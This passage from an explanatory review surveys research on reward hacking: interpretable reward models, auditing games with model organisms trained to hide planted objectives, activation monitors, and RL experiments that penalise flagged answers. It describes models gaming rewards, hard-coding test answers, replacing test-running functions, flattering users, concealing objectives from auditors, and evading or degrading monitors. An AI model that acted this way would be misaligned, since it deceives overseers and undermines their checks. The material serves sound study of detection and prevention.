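| Normal: both answers have the same style | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style | 46.2% | 53.5% |

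SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 7.3 points, but accuracy on easy pairs fell because formatting no longer helped as much. Overall accuracy barely changed. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so about 70% of the effect of style remained. Some of the remaining effect is probably a preference for length, which RM-Bench also varies and SteerRM did not target.

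Passing activations through an autoencoder also introduces error, because the reconstruction is never exact. In the layers Sun and colleagues used, reconstruction alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. *reward-lens* (2026) measured typical gaps of 4 to 10 points between better and worse answers for a version of Skywork, one of the same reward models. An error of one point would rarely matter for gaps that large but could reverse a close comparison.

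Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations from every answer. Skywork's accuracy rose to 81.5% on hard pairs but fell to 20.8% on easy ones, so it had acquired the opposite bias. They conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features, but their simpler method subtracted the full difference even from answers with no formatting. They did not test removing only as much of the signal as each answer contained, as Fein and colleagues' probe did for length.

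SteerRM needs enough example pairs and features chosen separately for each model. It raised Skywork's accuracy on hard pairs by 9.2 points with 500 example pairs, but by only 1.4 points with 100. Applying Skywork's features to another reward model, Tulu, raised its accuracy on hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its accuracy on easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2%.

### When a feature's name is misleading

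Sun and colleagues found the formatting features by comparing two versions of the same answer. The features' automatically generated names would not have helped. GPT-4o-mini named a feature that responds to the asterisks around bold text "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", and one that responds to headings and code blocks "terms related to software installation and usage instructions". Both names describe the subject of the passages and miss the formatting they shared. Someone reading only the names might conclude that the reward model gives higher rewards to installation guides.

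SAFER's feature descriptions have a similar problem. GPT-4o described SAFER's top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet the feature was more active in the preferred answers. It probably responds to the subject of harm or discrimination, which comes up both in harmful answers and in refusals that explain the harm.

Even a feature that reliably separates good answers from bad may track something incidental. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from a public collection of GRPO training outputs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations that a language model, rather than a reward model, produced for these answers, then selected the features that best separated the two groups. These features appeared to separate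 the groups very well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 when all 16,384 features were used. On this scale, 1 means tight, distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones.

The selected features are not necessarily signs of good reasoning, because the high-reward answers were also more often finished. About 99% of them put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward answers, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each answer's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed answer. Given one answer from each group, this classifier would pick the high-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that used only words and short phrases, with no access to activations, reached 84%.

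Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. Their evidence shows more clearly that surface text can explain the separation than that completeness does. Removing digits and phrases related to the final answer lowered the word-based classifier's score only to 83%, so vocabulary or topic may matter too. The estimate for the three structural facts was also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Still, anyone who finds a "quality" feature in a reward model can run the same easy check. If word count predicts the housing association's preferred summaries as well as a "thoroughness" feature does, there is little reason to think the feature measures thoroughness.

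### Building the features into the reward

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward model itself. Their largest version, SARM-4B, keeps the first half of an 8-billion-parameter language model and adds the part of a sparse autoencoder that converts activations into features. The reward is

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where each z is a feature's strength at the end of the answer and each w is a weight learned from human preferences. At most 192 features are active at once, so a developer can list every contribution to a score. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, this list accounts for the whole score.

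SARM-4B scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 71.8 for a version of Skywork nearly twice its size. Replacing its trained feature layer with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4. The researchers did not test an ordinary scoring layer on the same shortened network, so it is unclear whether the interpretable design helped or hurt accuracy. Increasing the weight of one safety feature raised the rewards of preferred answers to safety prompts and left other rewards largely unchanged.

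A complete list of feature contributions is useful only if the features are named accurately. One positively weighted feature in SARM is named "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include a standard closing line inviting further questions. If the feature responds to that line itself, a policy could earn extra reward by adding it to every answer. Training a policy on SARM would show whether this happens, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the reward model.

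### Scores for named qualities

Other reward models avoid the naming problem because their designers name the scores before training. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), adds a layer to a frozen, existing reward model to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Training fits these scores to ratings in the data, as described in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024). A second network, the gate, then learns from preference comparisons how much weight to give each score for a particular prompt.

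With such a model, the housing association could see that a summary got 9 for coverage and 3 for accuracy, and how much each score counted towards the total. But the accuracy score might still respond to something other than accuracy. Naming the scores does not remove hidden biases. QRM and URM, two of the reward models in the SteerRM study, combine scores for separate attributes, yet QRM was right on 87.8% of easy pairs and 47.5% of hard ones.

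One way to test a named score is to damage one quality of an answer and see which scores fall. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* for a reward model that gives five scores, each from 1 to 5, and averages them into a single reward. A language model edited 200 good answers to make each quality worse in turn, and human reviewers corrected the edits.

| Damaged quality | Average fall in its own score |
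|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 |
| Compliance with instructions | 0.633 |
| Clarity | 0.929 |
| Coverage | 0.140 |
| Fidelity to context | 0.174 |

In every case, the score for the damaged quality fell furthest, so the scores' names are at least partly accurate. But making an answer less clear also lowered its compliance score by 0.858, more than breaking the instructions did. Introducing errors lowered the average reward by at most 0.153, since no individual score fell by more than that. Reducing clarity lowered the average by at least 0.36 through the clarity and compliance scores alone. The edits may not have been equally severe, but these results suggest that a policy trained on this reward could gain more from clearer writing than from correcting facts.

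Some of this overlap may come from how people judge answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's ratings of AI models on seven attributes were strongly correlated, as if one general impression influenced them all, although each attribute also carried some information of its own. The theory in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) makes a related assumption that attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. Such overlap does little harm when a reward model ranks ordinary answers, but it means that five named scores computed from one network are not five independent checks. An exploit that improves the general impression could raise them all.

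### Reconstructing the reward from a trained policy

Inspection can also begin after training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers the reward a policy appears to follow by comparing its answers with those of its starting model. The method reverses the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer's original probability is scaled in proportion to exp(reward / β). If training made a padded summary 20 times as likely and halved the probability of a concise one, the padded summary's inferred reward is higher by β × log 40, or about 3.7β.

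The researchers trained a network to pick out the trained policy's answer when it was mixed with four answers from the starting model. The network's scores served as the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed and original rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. Policies trained on the reconstructions won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons against the original policies, where 50% would mean no difference.

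Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder. They flagged features whose contribution to the reward on known examples of hacking was more than two standard deviations above their normal contribution. For a policy with a length bias, they flagged 22 features and grouped them into needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule based on length.

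Finally, they retrained the policies with a penalty on the flagged features. In a test that used a gold reward model as the true reward, the true score rose from 3.52 to 4.38 and the gap between proxy and true scores shrank from 1.86 to 0.41. A KL penalty reduced the gap only to 1.42. For a policy that refused too often, the same method cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

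This is direct evidence that changing a reward through its features can reduce hacking in a trained policy. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to remove, and the researchers tested it on those same kinds of hacking. It also comes too late to prevent the first flawed training run. Because the reconstruction uses only the policy's answers, it cannot reveal a flaw in the original reward model that the policy has not yet exploited.

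## Detection tests on models with a known reward-hacking flaw

IR³ could remove reward hacking only after researchers had collected labelled examples of it. An auditor who examines an unfamiliar model has no such examples and doesn't know whether the model has a flaw. Researchers study this situation with auditing games, in which one group secretly trains a flaw into a model and a second group or an automated investigator tries to identify it. The first group knows what the flaw is, so it can score the answer, which is rarely possible with a flaw that arose by accident. Researchers call a model built for this purpose a model organism, after the animals biologists use to study disease.

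### A model trained to exploit reward models

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind about reward hacking in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on false claims that reward models have 52 specific biases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. According to these claims, reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and prefer answers that give a chemical element's atomic number in brackets. The trained model acted on the claims, so it might add chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it. Further training taught the model to conceal what it was doing.

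*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available language model. They trained it on invented documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and preference comparisons that discouraged the model from disclosing it. The demonstrations left out some of the biases so that researchers could test whether the model would exploit those too. If it did, it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly like, rather than just a list of habits.

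Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams examined the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Kocher and colleagues note that the work took tens of researcher-hours and was still not enough for every team. One successful approach used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active inside the model. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training against disclosure mostly affects what a model writes as the assistant, so text it writes as the user may still reveal what it has learned.

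The game showed that people can find a hidden objective of this kind, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often people succeed. A team also can't play again once it knows the answer. Later studies have therefore tried automated tools on the public replica.

Kocher and colleagues compared the replica with the model it was built from. Their method runs ordinary web text through both models, finds the words whose predicted scores rose most at each position, and counts which words appear most often. Variants of "AI" took the top four places, "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the biases) came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

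This would give an auditor a useful start, but Kocher and colleagues matched the words to biases on a list they already had. Someone who saw only the words "chocolate", "calcium" and "Kotlin" would still have to work out what they had in common.

Shenoy and colleagues instead trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. They built hundreds of models with known behaviours, trained a single add-on to make each one describe its behaviour correctly, and then attached it to models not used in training. The replica's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and 2 without it. They never revealed that the replica was optimising for reward model scores. A developer who corrected only those 16 biases would leave the other 36 and the general tendency behind them.

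### Which tools help an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues turned the auditing game into a repeatable test by using a language model as the auditor. They gave each of their versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two are closely related to reward hacking: writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, and adding loopholes when asked to write a reward function. Others, such as flattery and deferring to users who are wrong, resemble the agreeable tone that a flawed reward model can encourage. Several, including a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, have little to do with rewards.

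The researchers taught models each behaviour using either 40,000 documents that described it or a mix of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which gave 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows success rates over 16 attempts per model.

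| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools, which do not use the tested model's activations, work only because a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques had success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the auditor never tried it.

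Tools that read or altered activations helped the auditor in some cases. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped the auditor find one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With each of two prompting tools, the auditor found it in 15 of 16.

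An auditor can also fail to make good use of the right evidence from a tool. For a model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for hard-coded answers. With the honesty tool, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to make better use of such tools.

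Raw text completion probably scores higher in these tests than it would on a model that learned reward hacking from its reward. It succeeded on more than 80% of attempts with models trained on documents, but its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text, whereas a summariser that learned to pad from a biased reward model would have no such documents. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

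Shenoy and colleagues later reported a 59% success rate for their add-on with the same auditing setup, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues give 58.0% for raw text completion, so the add-on's advantage may be only about one percentage point.

Both figures are for an auditor that knows there is something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. A developer would also have to decide which of the ten guesses to act on.

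### Reading activations while a model writes

Unlike an audit of a model's general tendencies, a monitor has to judge individual responses. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, March 2026) tests whether a monitor can do this from a model's activations while the model is still writing. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a public dataset of responses that game their evaluation. They trained four more versions on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data.

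In each of the model's last four layers, the monitor uses sparse autoencoders to convert each token's activations into features. A simple classifier estimates the probability that these features came from the reward-hacking version. The monitor averages the estimates over all tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on the versions with 0% and 100% reward-hacking data, so the mixtures tested whether it would work on models it had not been trained on.

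The monitor's accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of hacks it catches. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

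The perfect scores in the first row mean that the monitor raised no false alarms on models trained only on ordinary data. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the other versions, and F1 alone is not enough to calculate one. A score of 0.90 could mean that the monitor catches 90% of hacks and that 90% of its flags are correct, or that it catches every hack but 18% of its flags are wrong.

False alarms matter most when hacking is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. If 1% of 10,000 responses are hacks, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so about 85% of its alarms are false.

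The results also can't show whether activations reveal more than text does. The researchers labelled responses as hacks or non-hacks using GPT-4o, which was given only the prompts and finished answers. Any disagreement with GPT-4o counted as an error by the monitor, even if the monitor had found a hack that left no sign in the text. A fair comparison would need a separate source of correct labels, such as an exact check of the answer.

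Another difficulty is that the classifier learned to recognise which version of a model wrote a response, not whether the response was a hack. The two versions learned from different datasets, so they may also differ in style or vocabulary. The monitor's average estimate generally rose with the share of reward-hacking data, but this would happen whether it was detecting hacks or only the dataset's style. A monitor that recognised only style could also get a high F1 score on a version that hacks most of the time, because flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.90 if 82% of them are hacks.

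The strongest argument for reading activations is that they could provide a warning before the answer is finished. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's hacking signal was strongest near the start and then faded, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that read only the first part of a response would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen. The F1 scores come from averages over complete answers, so they don't show how accurate an early warning would be.

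### When a simple check works just as well

A small 2026 experiment compared a probe with output checks on a task where the correct labels were certain. A model with half a billion parameters learned arithmetic through GRPO, graded by a program. The experimenter planted a bug in the program so that it also accepted the answer you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 + 3, it would accept both the correct answer, 16, and 40.

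At first the model never found the bug. The experimenter then printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a "previous attempt", included an example that copied it, and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model's accuracy fell from 64% to zero and it copied the wrong answer every time.

Given one hacked response and one honest one, a probe trained on the model's activations ranked the hacked response as more suspicious 99.8% of the time. But a simple check of whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time. Ranking responses by the size of the answer scored 98%, because replacing minus signs with plus signs makes the result larger. Before the model had written anything, the probe scored 56.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it gave no useful early warning.

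The experimenter then tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring at least four lines of working, without checking that the working was correct. The model could have written false steps that led to the copied answer, but it solved the problems instead, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It apparently never wrote convincing false working, so GRPO had none to reinforce. The experiment used one small model and single runs, so it can't rule out that larger models would write false working.

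The result makes sense for tasks whose answers a program can check. If the correct answer is available, comparing it with the model's answer takes less work than reading activations and catches any hack that produces a wrong answer. A probe could add more where the output looks the same whether or not the model took a shortcut. For example, if the housing association's summariser correctly guessed the outcome of a vote from the agenda, checking the summary would not reveal the shortcut, but the model's activations might.

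Text-based checks that rely on a language model are also easier to mislead than an exact comparison. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that explanations and code comments could make language-model judges miss hacks. This matters more when a detector's output is part of the reward.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

The arithmetic experiment produced reward hacking only with a lot of help. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had similar trouble on a larger scale. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, ranging from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs that the grader uses to calculate the expected answers. To test monitors and other defences, the group wanted reward hacking to develop through reinforcement learning.

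Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under several training methods, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts at the task that passed because the tests were incomplete. A detector trained with these attempts labelled as hacks would have learned partly to recognise ordinary bugs.

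EleutherAI then fine-tuned models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Because the same training affected the two models' unprompted behaviour so differently, a detection test on one might not predict results for the other.

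Despite this difficulty, reward hacking is not necessarily rare in training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 project by Sid Black and colleagues in which Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models hacked consistently during reinforcement learning on programming problems. However, those models had information about possible hacks from their prompts or from earlier training documents. EleutherAI had judged that explicitly prompting models to look for hacks was too unrepresentative of ordinary training. Whether a model discovers an exploit depends on the model, the task and what it has already learned, so planting the flaw is often the only practical way to get a reward-hacking model for a test.

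How researchers plant the flaw can strongly affect how easy it is to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to identify the habits with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

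The oracle led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 16.3% when a different model learned the habit by imitating the outputs of one that already had it, and 10.8% when the habit came from changes to the preference comparisons in a model's normal training. This last method is the closest of the seven to how biased human comparisons would affect a model. The housing association's training data, for instance, teaches padding only through many ordinary comparisons in which the longer summary won.

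Planting a flaw in a model can also make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. In one public collection, the models scored 14% lower than the original model on general conversation. In another, a tool that translates activations into likely next words revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool that fails on a badly damaged model might therefore still work on a normal one.

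The most direct evidence about flaws that nobody planted comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in models' ordinary responses and tested its causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma model, for example, gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

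They then gave another language model each original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a third tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in auditing games with planted flaws. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden objective, so this doesn't prove that the tools would miss reward hacking learned in training.

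Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to detect because they often appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. If a model's activations represent reward models while it is writing a recipe, an auditor has an obvious clue. Behaviour that arises naturally usually depends on something already in the prompt, so the relevant concept looks normal. In the housing association's summariser, a feature for thorough coverage would be active in both padded and good summaries, so an auditor would have little reason to suspect it.

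## Training experiments that feed an interpretability signal into the reward

If the housing association had a probe that recognised padding, it could subtract the probe's score from the reward and train on the result. Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever do this. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) attributes the strictest view, that nobody should train on interpretability signals, to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A probe used in the reward is another imperfect proxy, so training favours padded summaries that the probe misses as well as concise ones. The developer can then end up with a model that still pads and a probe that no longer detects it.

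The main reply comes from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe tends to ruin the probe without changing the behaviour. It argues that fairly simple changes prevent this, such as using the probe's score as a reward and running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. It also suggests that developers could keep one set of tools for training and another for testing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in a 2026 post that the question is reasonable to research, and Libon and colleagues agree that only experiments can settle it.

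### Two ways to use a probe's score

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish two ways a probe's score can affect training. Suppose a probe reads the summariser's activations and gives a summary a padding score of 3. If the association subtracts 3 from the reward, training makes that summary less likely. If it adds the score to the training loss instead, the algorithm calculates how each weight affects the score and changes the weights to reduce it. This can lower the score without changing a word of the summary.

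For one summary, the full gradient of such a penalty is

score × ∇ log p + ∇ score,

where p is the summary's probability and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. A penalty in the reward uses only the first term. A penalty in the loss uses the second, with or without the first.

Developers have a third option, screening, which drops flagged responses from training altogether.

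### Penalising flagged answers

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda tested reward penalties and screening in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). They built three public environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack without prompts or fine-tuning that encourage it. Earlier environments were either closed source or used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to prime the model.

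| Environment | Reward | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 point for matching a doctor's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5 |
| Short biographies | Number of facts, share that are true, and quality | Invented facts can raise the total |

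The researchers trained with GRPO and a KL penalty for 200 or 400 steps and ran every experiment with ten seeds. They counted a programming run as reward hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if accuracy fell below half its starting level.

One monitor was a probe trained on examples from other tasks. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, which judged each answer for signs of reward hacking. In the standard set-up, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as many as it could earn by passing the tests.

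Without a monitor, every run on the standard programming problems ended in reward hacking. Most runs still did when either the judge or the probe was used as a monitor. The researchers then closed the loophole and tested the trained models' programming. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than the starting model, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Models trained in an environment without the loophole did much better than both.

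### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues also simulated less accurate monitors by randomly flipping some of the answers' correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, both at preventing hacking and at preserving performance.

At 90% accuracy, a successful hack earns less on average than an honest attempt that compiles. The hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 of them nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.8. When hacking first spreads, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt that compiles averages about 1.55 points before penalties. False alarms on one attempt in ten lower that average by 0.3, to about 1.25.

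By the same arithmetic, a 70% monitor leaves hacking worth 1.4 and an honest attempt worth 0.65, so hacking should still be the better option. The monitor would need to be about 82.5% accurate to reverse this. The 70% monitor probably compared well with the realistic monitors mainly because they did badly.

Unlike the simulated monitors, a real judge makes errors that follow patterns. Suppose it also catches 90% of hacks at first, but the 10% it misses share some feature. Hacks with that feature always receive the full 3.5 points, so training makes them more common and the judge's accuracy falls. When errors are random, every kind of hack is equally likely to be caught, so training doesn't make the monitor less accurate.

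A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will prevent hacking. Wong and colleagues tried four judges that did about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but training with the more capable ones generally led to less hacking. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems once the loophole was closed, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

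### How strong the penalty should be

Hacking still increases the total reward if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty can make the policy learn mainly about the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. They then compared the average penalty early in training with the rest of the reward.

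When penalties made up more of the reward, hacking occurred in fewer runs (correlation −0.65). But probes also drifted more, meaning that they scored the trained model's activations lower than the starting model's for the same text. This relationship was weaker (correlation 0.24 in magnitude). Small or rare penalties had no effect on hacking. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it grow with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that wrote only wrong answers.

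A probe can drift even while it suppresses hacking, so a developer who checks only the model's behaviour can miss the drift. The researchers trained another probe on examples of the programming exploit from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with this probe as the monitor, the model never hacked and the probe didn't drift. In runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking but drifted about as much as the original probe had.

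Screening with a probe prevented drift completely, although some runs still hacked. Screening with a judge had no benefit. Fel and colleagues also found screening unreliable in a number puzzle where the model could open a forbidden file containing the answer. Before calculating advantages, they removed the attempts that opened the file, but this prevented hacking in only one of three seeds. A likely weakness of screening is that dropping a response, unlike penalising it, gives the policy no reason to avoid it.

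### Making honest work pay

The model initially solved only 20% of the standard programming problems. Wong and colleagues made two easier sets, of which it initially solved 38% and 49%. On the easiest set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than briefly delay hacking.

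When a monitor is present, the expected rewards partly explain this. With the simulated 90% monitor, a model that solves 20% of problems averages 0.8 points from an honest attempt, the same as from a hack. A model that solves 49% averages about 1.67 from an honest attempt. Without a monitor, a hack earns the full 3.5 points however easy the problems are, so easier problems must help in some other way, probably by giving GRPO enough honest successes to reinforce before the policy discovers the exploit.

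In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found more direct evidence for this with a similar programming exploit. Their models first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving problems honestly, and later cheated successfully. At each training step, they limited how many correct answers out of 256 responses the model could learn from. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, successful cheating took over sooner. With easier problems and no limit, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating.

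### Redesigned monitors

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the threshold so the monitors flagged more answers, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening.

In the medical task, the original probe had not reduced hacking. The redesigned probe cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The redesigned judge cut it by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the flaw.

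The biography results were more uneven. Neither original monitor helped, but the redesigned judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, mostly because of the lower threshold and the more capable model. The redesigned probe cut it by only 9 points. It caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. For this probe, the easier prompts and screening made the results slightly worse, so the recommendations don't apply everywhere.

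All of this depended on knowing the flaws well enough to label every hack. The researchers used labelled examples of the programming exploit to set the judge's threshold, which they found difficult to calibrate otherwise. The experiments also used one small model, and a larger one might find exploits that are harder to catch.

### Discounting answers that look like shortcuts

To avoid needing labelled hacks, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than programming. In each pair, one sentence described gaming a measure and the other doing the work properly. For example, one person closes support tickets without fixing anything, while another fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, then tested it on the other 20.

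During training, each response got a score for how far its activations lay along this direction, expressed as z, the number of standard deviations above its group's average. If z was positive, the method multiplied the reward by

1 − α × σ(z),

where α sets the strength and σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Responses with below-average scores kept their full reward, so the policy had no incentive to push the score ever lower.

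At the researchers' chosen strength of α = 2, the discount they describe takes away at least the whole reward from every response with an above-average shortcut score, because σ(z) is above 0.5 whenever z is positive. With α at 1, a hack one standard deviation above average would keep about 0.9 of its 3.5 points, still more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt that compiles. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, which hacked 84.0% of the time with α at 1 and 24.9% with α at 2.

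The table compares the main methods. The researchers measured hacking with the loophole open and the share of problems solved with it closed.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama 3.2 3B: hacking | Llama 3.2 3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Language-model judge as penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut score, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
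| Shortcut score, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

When trained without the loophole, the two models solved 15.2% and 6.8% of problems, so the multiplied version recovered much of the lost ability. It also reduced hacking in two Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%. When the researchers trained Phi-4-mini and Llama without the loophole, the discount barely reduced performance, even though it must have penalised some honest answers.

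It is less clear that the improvement came from reading activations. The same shortcut score did much worse than the judge when the researchers subtracted it from the reward, and somewhat better than the judge when they multiplied the reward by it. The form of the penalty therefore mattered more than the source of the signal, and a different form might also have improved the judge's penalty.

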